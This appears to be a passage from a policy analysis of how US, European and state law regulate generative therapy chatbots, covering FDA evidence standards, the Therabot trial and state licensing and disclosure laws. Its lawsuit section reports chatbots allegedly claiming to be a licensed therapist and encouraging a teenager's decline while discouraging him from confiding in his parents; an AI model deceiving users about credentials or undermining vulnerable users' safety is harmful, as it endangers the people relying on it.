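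If these products were regulated as medical devices, their makers would not know what to prove, because device trials measure effects on a condition and a companion meant for everyone has no particular condition to treat. Foreseeability is a better basis for narrow duties, such as responding safely to suicidal messages, than for classifying a product as a device.

Regulators could require companies to make their models refuse medical and therapeutic requests. Weissman and colleagues found that written instructions did not achieve this in 2024, although training might work better. Refusal can also be the wrong aim, as their overdose scenario shows. GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services, starting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and giving naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Bystanders are supposed to do these things, yet CPR and naloxone advice meets the FDA's criteria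 for a device.

A broad duty to decline mental health questions would require chatbots to refuse a man asking how to support his depressed wife or a student asking how CBT works. It could also harm people who are refused just after admitting to suicidal thoughts. In Slingshot's example, Ash does not answer the question about the tall building but continues the conversation. Regulators could test for that behaviour directly.

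*If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, a commentary from December 2025, argues that language models providing "therapy-like functions" should be regulated as medical devices. Companies could then no longer avoid device regulation by changing a product's label. The example chatbot would be a device under all three labels, and so would Ash.

The idea works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because device law authorises whole products, and therapy may take up only a few minutes of a product's use. The same model can format a spreadsheet and then lead its user through a CBT exercise. Self-help books contain such exercises too, so the rule would need a reason to treat chatbot-delivered exercises differently. Under the British functionality test, the reason would be that a chatbot, unlike a book, responds to the individual. But that reason would also cover a chatbot that helps someone plan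 a workout routine to improve their mood.

Device status would also impose heavy duties. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that British and European rules require manufacturers to assess and validate changes to a device, and that existing general models probably do not meet device standards. The maker of a general model might have to repeat that work for every medical use its customers discover. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new form of authorisation not tied to particular conditions, but they concede that no one knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of such a broad product.

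### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Courts can deal with harm from a chatbot without deciding whether it is a medical device. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Her complaint alleged, among other things, that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed therapist.

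In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product under product liability law where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its chats. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his decline and discouraged him from confiding in them. Coder's slides, which include material from May 2026, list the case as ongoing, along with suits over the deaths of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who used Character.AI, and 24-year-old Zane Shamblin, who used ChatGPT.

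Product liability law in the United States generally considers reasonably foreseeable use, so a disclaimer protects a company less than it does under device law, though it may still help. Coder thinks a company may face limited liability if it does not market a general model as a clinical tool, even if users rely on it for therapy. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and families have to prove that the chatbot contributed to it. Someone whose depression fails to improve after months with a useless chatbot is unlikely to sue, whereas device review would have required evidence that the chatbot works.

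The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, among them Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders do not themselves require companies to change their chatbots.

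The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, whether or not a product is a medical device. This power suits chatbots that pose as licensed therapists, which two researchers told the FDA's advisers are common. It is less useful when the maker of a general assistant truthfully says the assistant is not a therapist but users treat it as one anyway.

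## How regulators grade risk and evidence for generative chatbots

The FDA has not yet settled how much evidence a company must provide to get a generative chatbot authorised. Its thinking so far appears in the records of an advisory committee meeting on 6 November 2025 and in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. In both, the evidence expected depends on what the chatbot does, who uses it and how closely a clinician supervises it, although the technology is a large language model in every case.

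### One chatbot in five uses

The committee discussed the hypothetical prescription chatbot that resembles Label C. In the FDA's (2025) question sheet, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient is sometimes tearful because of growing stress and has consistently refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes the chatbot for the patient to use alone at home. It is a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. This already goes further than the FDA clearance for Rejoyn, which is an addition to clinician-managed outpatient care.

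The FDA then changed the use in steps, supposing that the company sold the chatbot over the counter, then let it diagnose depression by itself, then extended it to several conditions "related to sadness". The FDA separately asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger. The table combines the members' answers from the FDA minutes and the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

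| Use | What the members wanted |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | A full clinical evaluation before prescribing, a plan for worsening symptoms, and trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Use in mild depression only, evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
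| Over the counter, with diagnosis by the chatbot | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways to rule out other illnesses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or call in a human |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | All of this to a very high standard, plus several layers of assessment, validated biomarkers and long-term research |
| For patients aged 21 or younger | Large paediatric trials run by specialists, a design for each age group, strict limits on use and continuous oversight by clinicians |

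Even if the software stays the same, dropping the prescription requirement removes the doctor who would have checked whether drug use or a metabolic illness was causing the symptoms and agreed with the patient on what to do in a crisis. Someone or something else then has to do that work, and the members wanted proof that it gets done.

Adding diagnosis changes what the software does. The members thought that AI systems could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal intent. Models have improved in the year since, but the members' proposed test, agreement with clinicians, would still work for a much better model.

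The members considered the multi-condition chatbot the riskiest of the over-the-counter versions because each additional condition makes it easier to mistake one illness for another. They also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while others got human care. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use for children and adolescents.

Even the prescription version would need a demanding trial. The members wanted researchers to exclude as few people as possible, since real patients often have more than one condition. They also wanted the trial to measure more than PHQ-9 questionnaire scores, including how well patients function in daily life and how many dangerous messages the chatbot missed. Testing would begin with clinicians supervising.

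The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. One of its suggestions was to first agree on a common scale for the autonomy and impact of these devices. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, had told the members about the six-level scale carmakers use for self-driving vehicles. Nine months later, the FDA published its own scale for discussion.

### The two-axis grid

The FDA states that the August 2026 paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency expects in applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

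The centrepiece is a grid with two axes. One axis is the activity that the software performs, and Innolitics lists four positions on it:

- information that does not direct the user to do anything, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that directs an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care
- action that a clinician supervises
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

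In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a device acts more independently, fewer people can catch a wrong output, so harm becomes more likely.

Under the approach described in the paper, the FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Reviewers would consider how a long conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with information can end in instructions. They would also count sending everybody to hospital as a harm. Software for patients may need tighter control than software for clinicians because, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)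 explains, patients often lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

Under Label C, the example chatbot belongs near the severe end of the consequence axis, because a bad reply could make a suicidal crisis worse.

The chatbot's position on the activity axis is less obvious. A suggestion to take a walk tomorrow is information that directs an action. But the conversation is also the treatment, and a program that delivers treatment without a clinician looks like fully autonomous action. The axis suits software that recommends or orders something outside the conversation, such as a drug or a scan. European Rule 11 is hard to apply for the same reason, because it refers to information used for decisions. The cautious choice for the company is to assume "fully autonomous" unless it employs clinicians to review the sessions, which would move the chatbot one step down.

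If the chatbot is a device under Label B, its activity is the same as under Label C, but the intended consequences are milder. The difference may still be small, because reviewers would look at realistic conversations, and some people who buy a product for low mood will be severely depressed. The grid applies only to devices, so Label A probably has no place on it.

"Autonomous" here means only that the output reaches the patient without going through a clinician, and an inspector can verify that by looking at how the company runs the service.

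The FDA's grid is less precise than the European one, which gives a risk class in every cell. A company can use the FDA's grid to work out that its chatbot is high-risk, but Covington points out that the FDA does not say how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much testing each region would require.

### Assessing a chatbot as a clinician is assessed

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to evidence, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares to the way doctors are evaluated. Medical schools and licensing boards examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, watch the doctor work under supervision, and keep checking afterwards, because they cannot test the doctor on every possible patient. Examiners face the same problem with a chatbot that takes open-ended inputs, since they cannot try every possible conversation.

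Others proposed the idea before the FDA did. According to Innolitics, the paper cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), as well as Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025) and Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026). Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, had also suggested clinician credentialing as a model at the November 2025 meeting. Arean's version would include reviewing the development team, reading transcripts or simulated sessions, and ongoing surveillance. The learner-driver scheme that the British commission recommended rests on similar reasoning.

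The FDA would adapt the idea to device law, so passing would not license a chatbot to practise. Whether the law should reserve therapy for licensed humans is a separate question for legislators.

#### Ten elements to benchmark

Assessment would start with benchmarking, which means running many standardised tests without patients. The FDA proposes ten elements, and reviewers would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. The table paraphrases Innolitics' account of the elements.

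| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether the device escalates in time as a conversation develops, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to trick prompts, emotional pressure and gradual drift; refusing too much also fails |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
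| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on one explanation too early |
| Calculation | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Plain wording, empathy, coercive language, and whether users trust the output too readily |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
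| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing errors in tools, and human checks before irreversible steps |

For the example chatbot, staying within scope matters far more than calculation. If a user doing a CBT exercise begins to talk about a dead parent, a chatbot fails the test if it refuses to continue or starts giving advice about antidepressants. Empathy is listed as a quality of communication, so testers can rate how empathetic the replies sound without asking whether the software feels anything.

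The company would have to test the finished chatbot, with all its instructions and filters. A good score for the underlying foundation model would not be enough. This follows from regulating by function, because careless instructions can make a safe general model unsafe for therapy, and good safeguards can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, leading models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble what patients write. The FDA wants companies to set their methods and pass marks in advance and to use judges who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. The judge could be a language model that meets the same independence requirement. This would make it affordable to grade tens of thousands of replies, but the judge might miss the same problems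 the chatbot does, so human experts would need to check a sample of the grades.

#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot show how patients respond, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on inputs that real patients have already produced.
2. *Shadow deployment* runs it during actual care but hides its outputs from everyone involved in that care.
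3. *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors who play patients.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge the device's outputs in real cases.
5. *Prospective studies* follow new patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The early forms suit a device that reads a scan better than one that provides therapy. A recorded therapy session contains the patient's answers to a human therapist, and the patient might have answered the chatbot differently. A retrospective test can therefore check single replies but not a whole session. Shadow deployment has the same limit. Actors are more useful because they can respond to whatever the chatbot writes and can portray a suicidal patient without putting anyone in danger.

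None of the first three can show that depression improves. Clinicians who read transcripts could judge whether the chatbot delivers CBT properly, and the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel or with a median clinician. But good technique does not guarantee that the patient gets better. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device, but one would be hard to avoid for Label C, and the existing rules for computerised behavioural therapy already call for clinical data.

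#### Objections to the approach

Passing a licensing exam is weaker evidence of competence for a chatbot than for a doctor. The exam works for people partly because those who can answer the questions usually have wider competence as well. At the November 2025 meeting, Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, said that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but often failed to recognise impossible questions and answered them with high confidence. He cited research suggesting that their answers often reflect test-taking skill. The FDA's elements on uncertainty and reliability address this problem, although a model can also learn to pass tests of both.

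Scale further weakens the comparison with human therapists, because a flaw in a chatbot can reach every user at once, whereas a poor therapist harms only some of their own patients. Chatbots should therefore probably meet a higher standard than the average clinician for errors that could kill someone. At the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team argued against expecting perfection and used human performance as the benchmark, as with self-driving cars.

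Lenz objects on more practical grounds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already carry out, and that the new vocabulary may confuse them. Lenz also thinks the FDA has skipped a step, because companies need to know how to specify what a generative device should do before they can set pass marks for it. This gap is serious for a therapeutic chatbot, because two good therapists can answer the same sentence differently, and the specification has to allow both answers while excluding harmful ones.

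Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers also question the FDA's legal authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Congress gave the FDA power over medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. The FDA can answer that it would only be borrowing a method of testing. That answer is stronger for a chatbot with one stated purpose than for software intended for any patient with any complaint.

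It is also unresolved who is responsible when a chatbot causes harm. A licensing board can suspend a doctor, and patients can sue for malpractice, but a chatbot cannot be held accountable, so someone else must be. Jacobson told the committee that developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that medical provider groups agree, because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

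#### After the comment period

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked the agency to refine them and use them to guide risk management and evidence. It also asked the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

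A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to inform future guidance, and in November Reuter reported that the FDA still planned to develop a policy. This could take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came later. In the meantime, the FDA may make policy through individual decisions, so the first company to win authorisation for a generative therapist could shape the standard for others.

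### What the Therabot trial tested

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot as a treatment, published by Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, shows how much depends on the trial's design. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

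Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three problems. An effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores, and by convention 0.8 is large. The effect sizes were 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Because people improved even without the chatbot, a study with no control group would have greatly overstated its benefit.

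Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that during the Therabot trial, the team monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when a participant needed clinical help. A classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, flagged possible crises and offered the user ways to get help. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with a human safety team. On the FDA's grid, this is closer to supervised than to autonomous action, and the results are weaker evidence for a chatbot that people download and use without monitoring.

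Keeping such a team would be expensive for a product with a million users. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI uses licensed counsellors to intervene in risky conversations, told the committee that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users. Otherwise a company could employ one counsellor for all its users and claim human oversight.

Jacobson's laboratory also learned that the training data matter. Its early models, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote its own training conversations and had experts review them. The trial's results apply to that product, and a company that connects another model to a therapy script cannot use them as evidence for its own product.

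#### The problem with waiting lists

A waiting list controls for the passage of time, but not for attention or hope. Participants who know they have received the treatment may expect to improve and report that they did, while those who know they are waiting may put off other steps that would help. The Therabot trial cannot show how much of the difference between groups came from the chatbot's CBT techniques and how much came from having something responsive to talk to every day.

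The cause of a patient's improvement matters to a regulator, though it may not matter to the patient, because the company claims to deliver a particular treatment and a cheaper or safer product might achieve the same effect. The committee considered waiting-list control groups less than ideal for this kind of study. John Torous, a committee member, raised the same concern about the wider research on digital tools with Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates such products for health plans and employers. Pearson agreed that the concern was valid and added that digital tools help most when people are receiving no other care.

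A better control gives the comparison group a plausible task. In the trial of Rejoyn, the control group did a memory exercise on their phones that took as much time and attention as the real program but left out its emotional content and therapy lessons. A sham chatbot is harder to design, because a pleasant and attentive one may help people, and participants will guess that a dull one is the sham.

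Researchers can compare a generative chatbot with an active control, such as an established treatment or a scripted program. The Woebot trial did this by comparing rule-based and generative versions of one program, but it mainly assessed safety and user experience. To show that generative replies treat depression better than scripted ones, researchers would need a larger and longer trial that measures symptoms.

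Experts disagreed about what the existing evidence shows. Jacobson told the committee that Therabot had brought strong improvements. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. The Therabot trial is evidence that the chatbot helps more than doing nothing, at least when humans monitor the chats. It was not designed to test whether a chatbot can replace a therapist, and it does not show that one can.

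### When the function changes after approval

A trial tests one version of a chatbot, but companies often replace the language model it runs on. Suppose the maker of the example chatbot switches to a newer model that agrees with users more readily. When someone writes that everybody dislikes them, the old version would ask for evidence, while the new one might express sympathy and accept the claim. The label, screens and exercises are the same, but the chatbot no longer does what the trial tested.

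The change may come from another company, because many device makers rent a foundation model from a large developer, which may update it on its own schedule. Lenz notes that performance can also deteriorate without any distinct modification. For instance, users may start to bring problems that were rare among trial participants.

American law lets companies plan for updates through a predetermined change control plan. In its application, a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time. Yujan Shrestha's firm, Innolitics, compares this to having the tests approved in advance.

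UpDoc's plan for its insulin product protects the fixed rules that calculate the dose. A generative therapist has no such rules, so its plan would have to define an acceptable update by test results. The FDA suggests rerunning the original benchmarks and comparing the scores. This would catch a model that had become worse at recognising emergencies, but it would show that the new model still relieves depression only if researchers had first established that the benchmark scores predict how patients fare. Arean advised the committee that any new therapeutic strategy a model develops should go through a separate trial.

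The FDA asks about contracts and technical controls for updates that come from a supplier. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model. An Innolitics author has also proposed rerunning tests every night to catch changes the supplier did not announce.

The FDA has also suggested a *foundation model device master file*. A model developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the developer to a gel capsule maker that may not want to share its recipe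 with the drug company using the capsule, even though the regulator needs the recipe to assess the drug.

Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose so much. Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a general model, so it may decide that filing is not worth the effort. Device makers could push developers to file by choosing suppliers that do, provided that several suppliers are good enough.

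### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include periodic benchmarks, independent clinicians who review samples of real conversations, and automatic checks for declining performance.

Innolitics argues strongly for accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It says a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, costs a small company money before it has earned any, and cannot reveal failures that nobody has predicted. The consultancy's clients would benefit from the change, but the argument about rare failures is sound. If none of 100 trial participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate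 there is roughly a 5% chance of seeing no cases. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, researchers would need about 30,000 participants. No company will run a therapy trial of that size before launch, but a popular app could reach that many users within weeks.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed waiting until after sale to address drift. He told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. A company may also use the agency's authorisation of an autonomous chatbot as a shield against people it has harmed. Diana Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly.

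Lenz is sceptical for a different reason. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. Some of the monitoring ideas may also need new legal authority. Current quality rules require new verification when the design changes, which does not help when performance declines without a design change.

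Proposals also differed on who would do the monitoring. Jacobson wanted developers to evaluate their own systems while the FDA audits the process. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted the FDA to require testing interfaces so that independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test the models. Their method uses simulated patients in a laboratory. The FDA received over 100 comments in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, MedTech Dive reported. Patients called for stronger reporting, while device companies asked the agency to use its existing rules.

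The trade makes more sense for rare harms than for effectiveness. Reviewers can find a dangerous reply in the transcripts, but an ineffective chatbot is harder to detect because many users will recover anyway and others will stop using it. Without a comparison group, the company cannot tell whether the chatbot caused a user's recovery. A reasonable rule for Label C would therefore require a randomised trial before sale to show that the treatment works, and monitoring afterwards to find harms that the trial was too small to detect.

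### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in TEMPO, a pilot that includes Limbic. The pilot covers digital health devices generally, not only generative ones. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the usual rules on informed consent and ethics review for research.

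To qualify for the pilot's exemption, a device must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. The company can offer it under the exemption only through ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The company should report problems and progress regularly, for example every six months, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorisation eventually. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

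The FDA announced the glucose monitor company Dexcom as the first participant in its digital device pilot on 22 July 2026, and three more companies followed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* identifies two whose products use generative AI: Cadence, which works on high blood pressure, and Limbic. Limbic's service, Unpacked, is the closest real counterpart to the example chatbot under Label C. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Unpacked's scheduled phone sessions last 20 minutes and have clinician oversight.

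The fourth participant, SonderMind, offers an app for anxiety and depression to be used alongside therapy or medication. According to MedTech Dive, the app is not for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions help keep the risk low enough for the pilot, but a patient can become suicidal after enrolling, so the supervising clinician still has to watch for signs of this.

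The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work for the uses in the pilot. The data may eventually help answer that. The FDA's list of useful items in a company's proposal includes performance goals and a statistical analysis plan, but not a control group.

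## Laws that depend on the chatbot not being human

Even if the FDA authorised the example chatbot under Label C ("treats major depressive disorder") after a successful randomised trial, the company would probably break the law by offering it to the public in Illinois, because Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people.

This rule is status-based, meaning it depends on what the provider is. Under device law, a chatbot with a risky purpose can reach the market if its maker has good enough evidence. Under the Illinois rule, no trial result can make a chatbot eligible, because a chatbot cannot hold a licence. Both kinds of rule exist in the United States because the FDA regulates medical products while the states decide who may practise a profession. Five more states restricted therapy chatbots in 2026, mostly through that licensing power, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots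 in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

Other state laws are narrower. Some prohibit companies from presenting a chatbot as a professional, and others require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

### Bans on AI providing therapy

The governor of Illinois signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapy means services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The state's professional regulation department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

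The Act also limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping if they take full responsibility for it. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, "detect emotions or mental states", or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress.

Label C clearly falls under the ban. Label B ("for low mood") probably does too, since relieving low mood improves someone's mental health. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and under Label A ("helps you unwind") the company could argue that its exercises are self-help. So whether the Illinois ban applies depends partly on marketing, as it does with device law, and a company can try to avoid both by changing the label.

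Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems that a company has "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a natural person provided it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. An official applying the ban has to decide whether the chatbot's work would be professional care if a human did it. The ban is therefore triggered by the system's function, although the consequence depends on its status as an AI. The example chatbot probably meets the test under Label C. A general-purpose chatbot probably does not, because nobody programmed it specifically for therapy, even if far more people use it that way.

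Nevada also bars clinicians from using AI in care they give directly to patients, and public schools from using it to do a counsellor's mental health work. Both may still use AI for administrative tasks.

The 2026 laws mostly follow Illinois. In Colorado, a professional may let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client only if all three interact in real time, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Rhode Island's ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Vermont treats violations of its ban as breaches of consumer protection law, so both private parties and the attorney general can sue.

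### Bans on claiming to be a professional

Nevada's law separately forbids companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. The same $15,000 maximum applies. Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a similar ban in Nebraska that starts in July 2027.

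California already barred unlicensed people from using certain professional titles. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term that implies a licensed human is providing the advice or care. Licensing boards enforce the law and can seek injunctions. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

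The California rules cover terms in a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so they seem to cover a chatbot's replies. American device law, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether a generated sentence is a statement by the company. Nevada's law is more lenient than California's because it applies when a company makes the claim itself or "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make it. A company might therefore escape liability for a reply it neither wanted nor expected.

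Title bans are the easiest status-based rules to defend. Any claim that software holds a therapist's licence is false, however good its therapy is. The Character.ai character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" is an obvious target. But a title ban does little about bad treatment, because a company can remove the word "therapist" from its product and leave the conversations unchanged.

### Duties to disclose that the user is talking to a machine

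The third group of laws lets chatbots operate but requires disclosure. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, applies to mental health chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) apply to companion chatbots. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers nearly every AI system that interacts directly with people.

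| Law | What it covers | When the user must be told | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Generative chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to help with a mental health condition | Before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; for known minors, always, with reminders at least every three hours | Private lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
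| New York | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems intended to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Other states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, and the intervals between reminders vary by state. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

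Companion laws apply to some products that device law does not cover. New York defines a companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. If the example chatbot remembers yesterday's troubling thought and asks about it today, it probably does all three, although the company could dispute whether a set of exercises simulates a relationship.

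California defines a companion as "able to sustain a relationship", while New York defines it as only simulating one. An official in New York can check the three features without deciding whether a real relationship exists.

California and New York also require companies to refer users who send suicidal messages to crisis services. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many referrals they made. The New York law explicitly requires companies to have a way to detect suicidal messages, which is hard to reconcile with the Illinois ban on letting AI detect mental states. Read literally, the Illinois Act could prevent a therapist from using software that warns when a client becomes suicidal between sessions.

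Beyond disclosure, Utah's law bars companies from selling users' messages or using them to choose advertisements. It excludes products that only provide scripted output, such as guided meditations, so its coverage depends partly on functionality, as the MHRA's test does.

Article 50 of the AI Act is the broadest of these rules because it covers chatbots built for any purpose, not only therapy or companionship. It exempts systems that are obviously artificial to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act doesn't reserve therapy for humans, so it allows a chatbot that a notified body has certified to provide it, as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

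### An authorised device can still break a therapy law

Illinois makes no exception for devices that the FDA has authorised. A company whose chatbot is available only by prescription could argue that it does not offer therapy "to the public", but this argument is untested. A psychiatrist's prescription would not clearly help either, because the Act's definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians. A psychologist who supervised the chatbot would break the rule against letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients.

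Limbic's phone therapy service, Unpacked, would face the same problem. The TEMPO pilot requires clinician oversight, but that oversight would not make the calls legal in Illinois. In Colorado, the clinician would apparently have to join each call.

The Illinois ban may also cover software without AI, because it applies to any company that offers therapy and mentions AI only as one means of doing so. If so, it could apply to Rejoyn, even though the FDA has cleared it. The state seems unlikely to enforce the Act that way, but none of the Act's exceptions clearly protects Rejoyn.

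Bans of this kind most affect companies that say openly what their products treat. A company that runs trials and seeks authorisation has to claim a medical purpose, which puts it under the ban, while a competitor with no evidence can sell similar exercises as self-help. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada could deny its residents safe and effective treatment. For generative chatbots, this harm is mostly hypothetical until the FDA authorises one for mental health, which it has not yet done.

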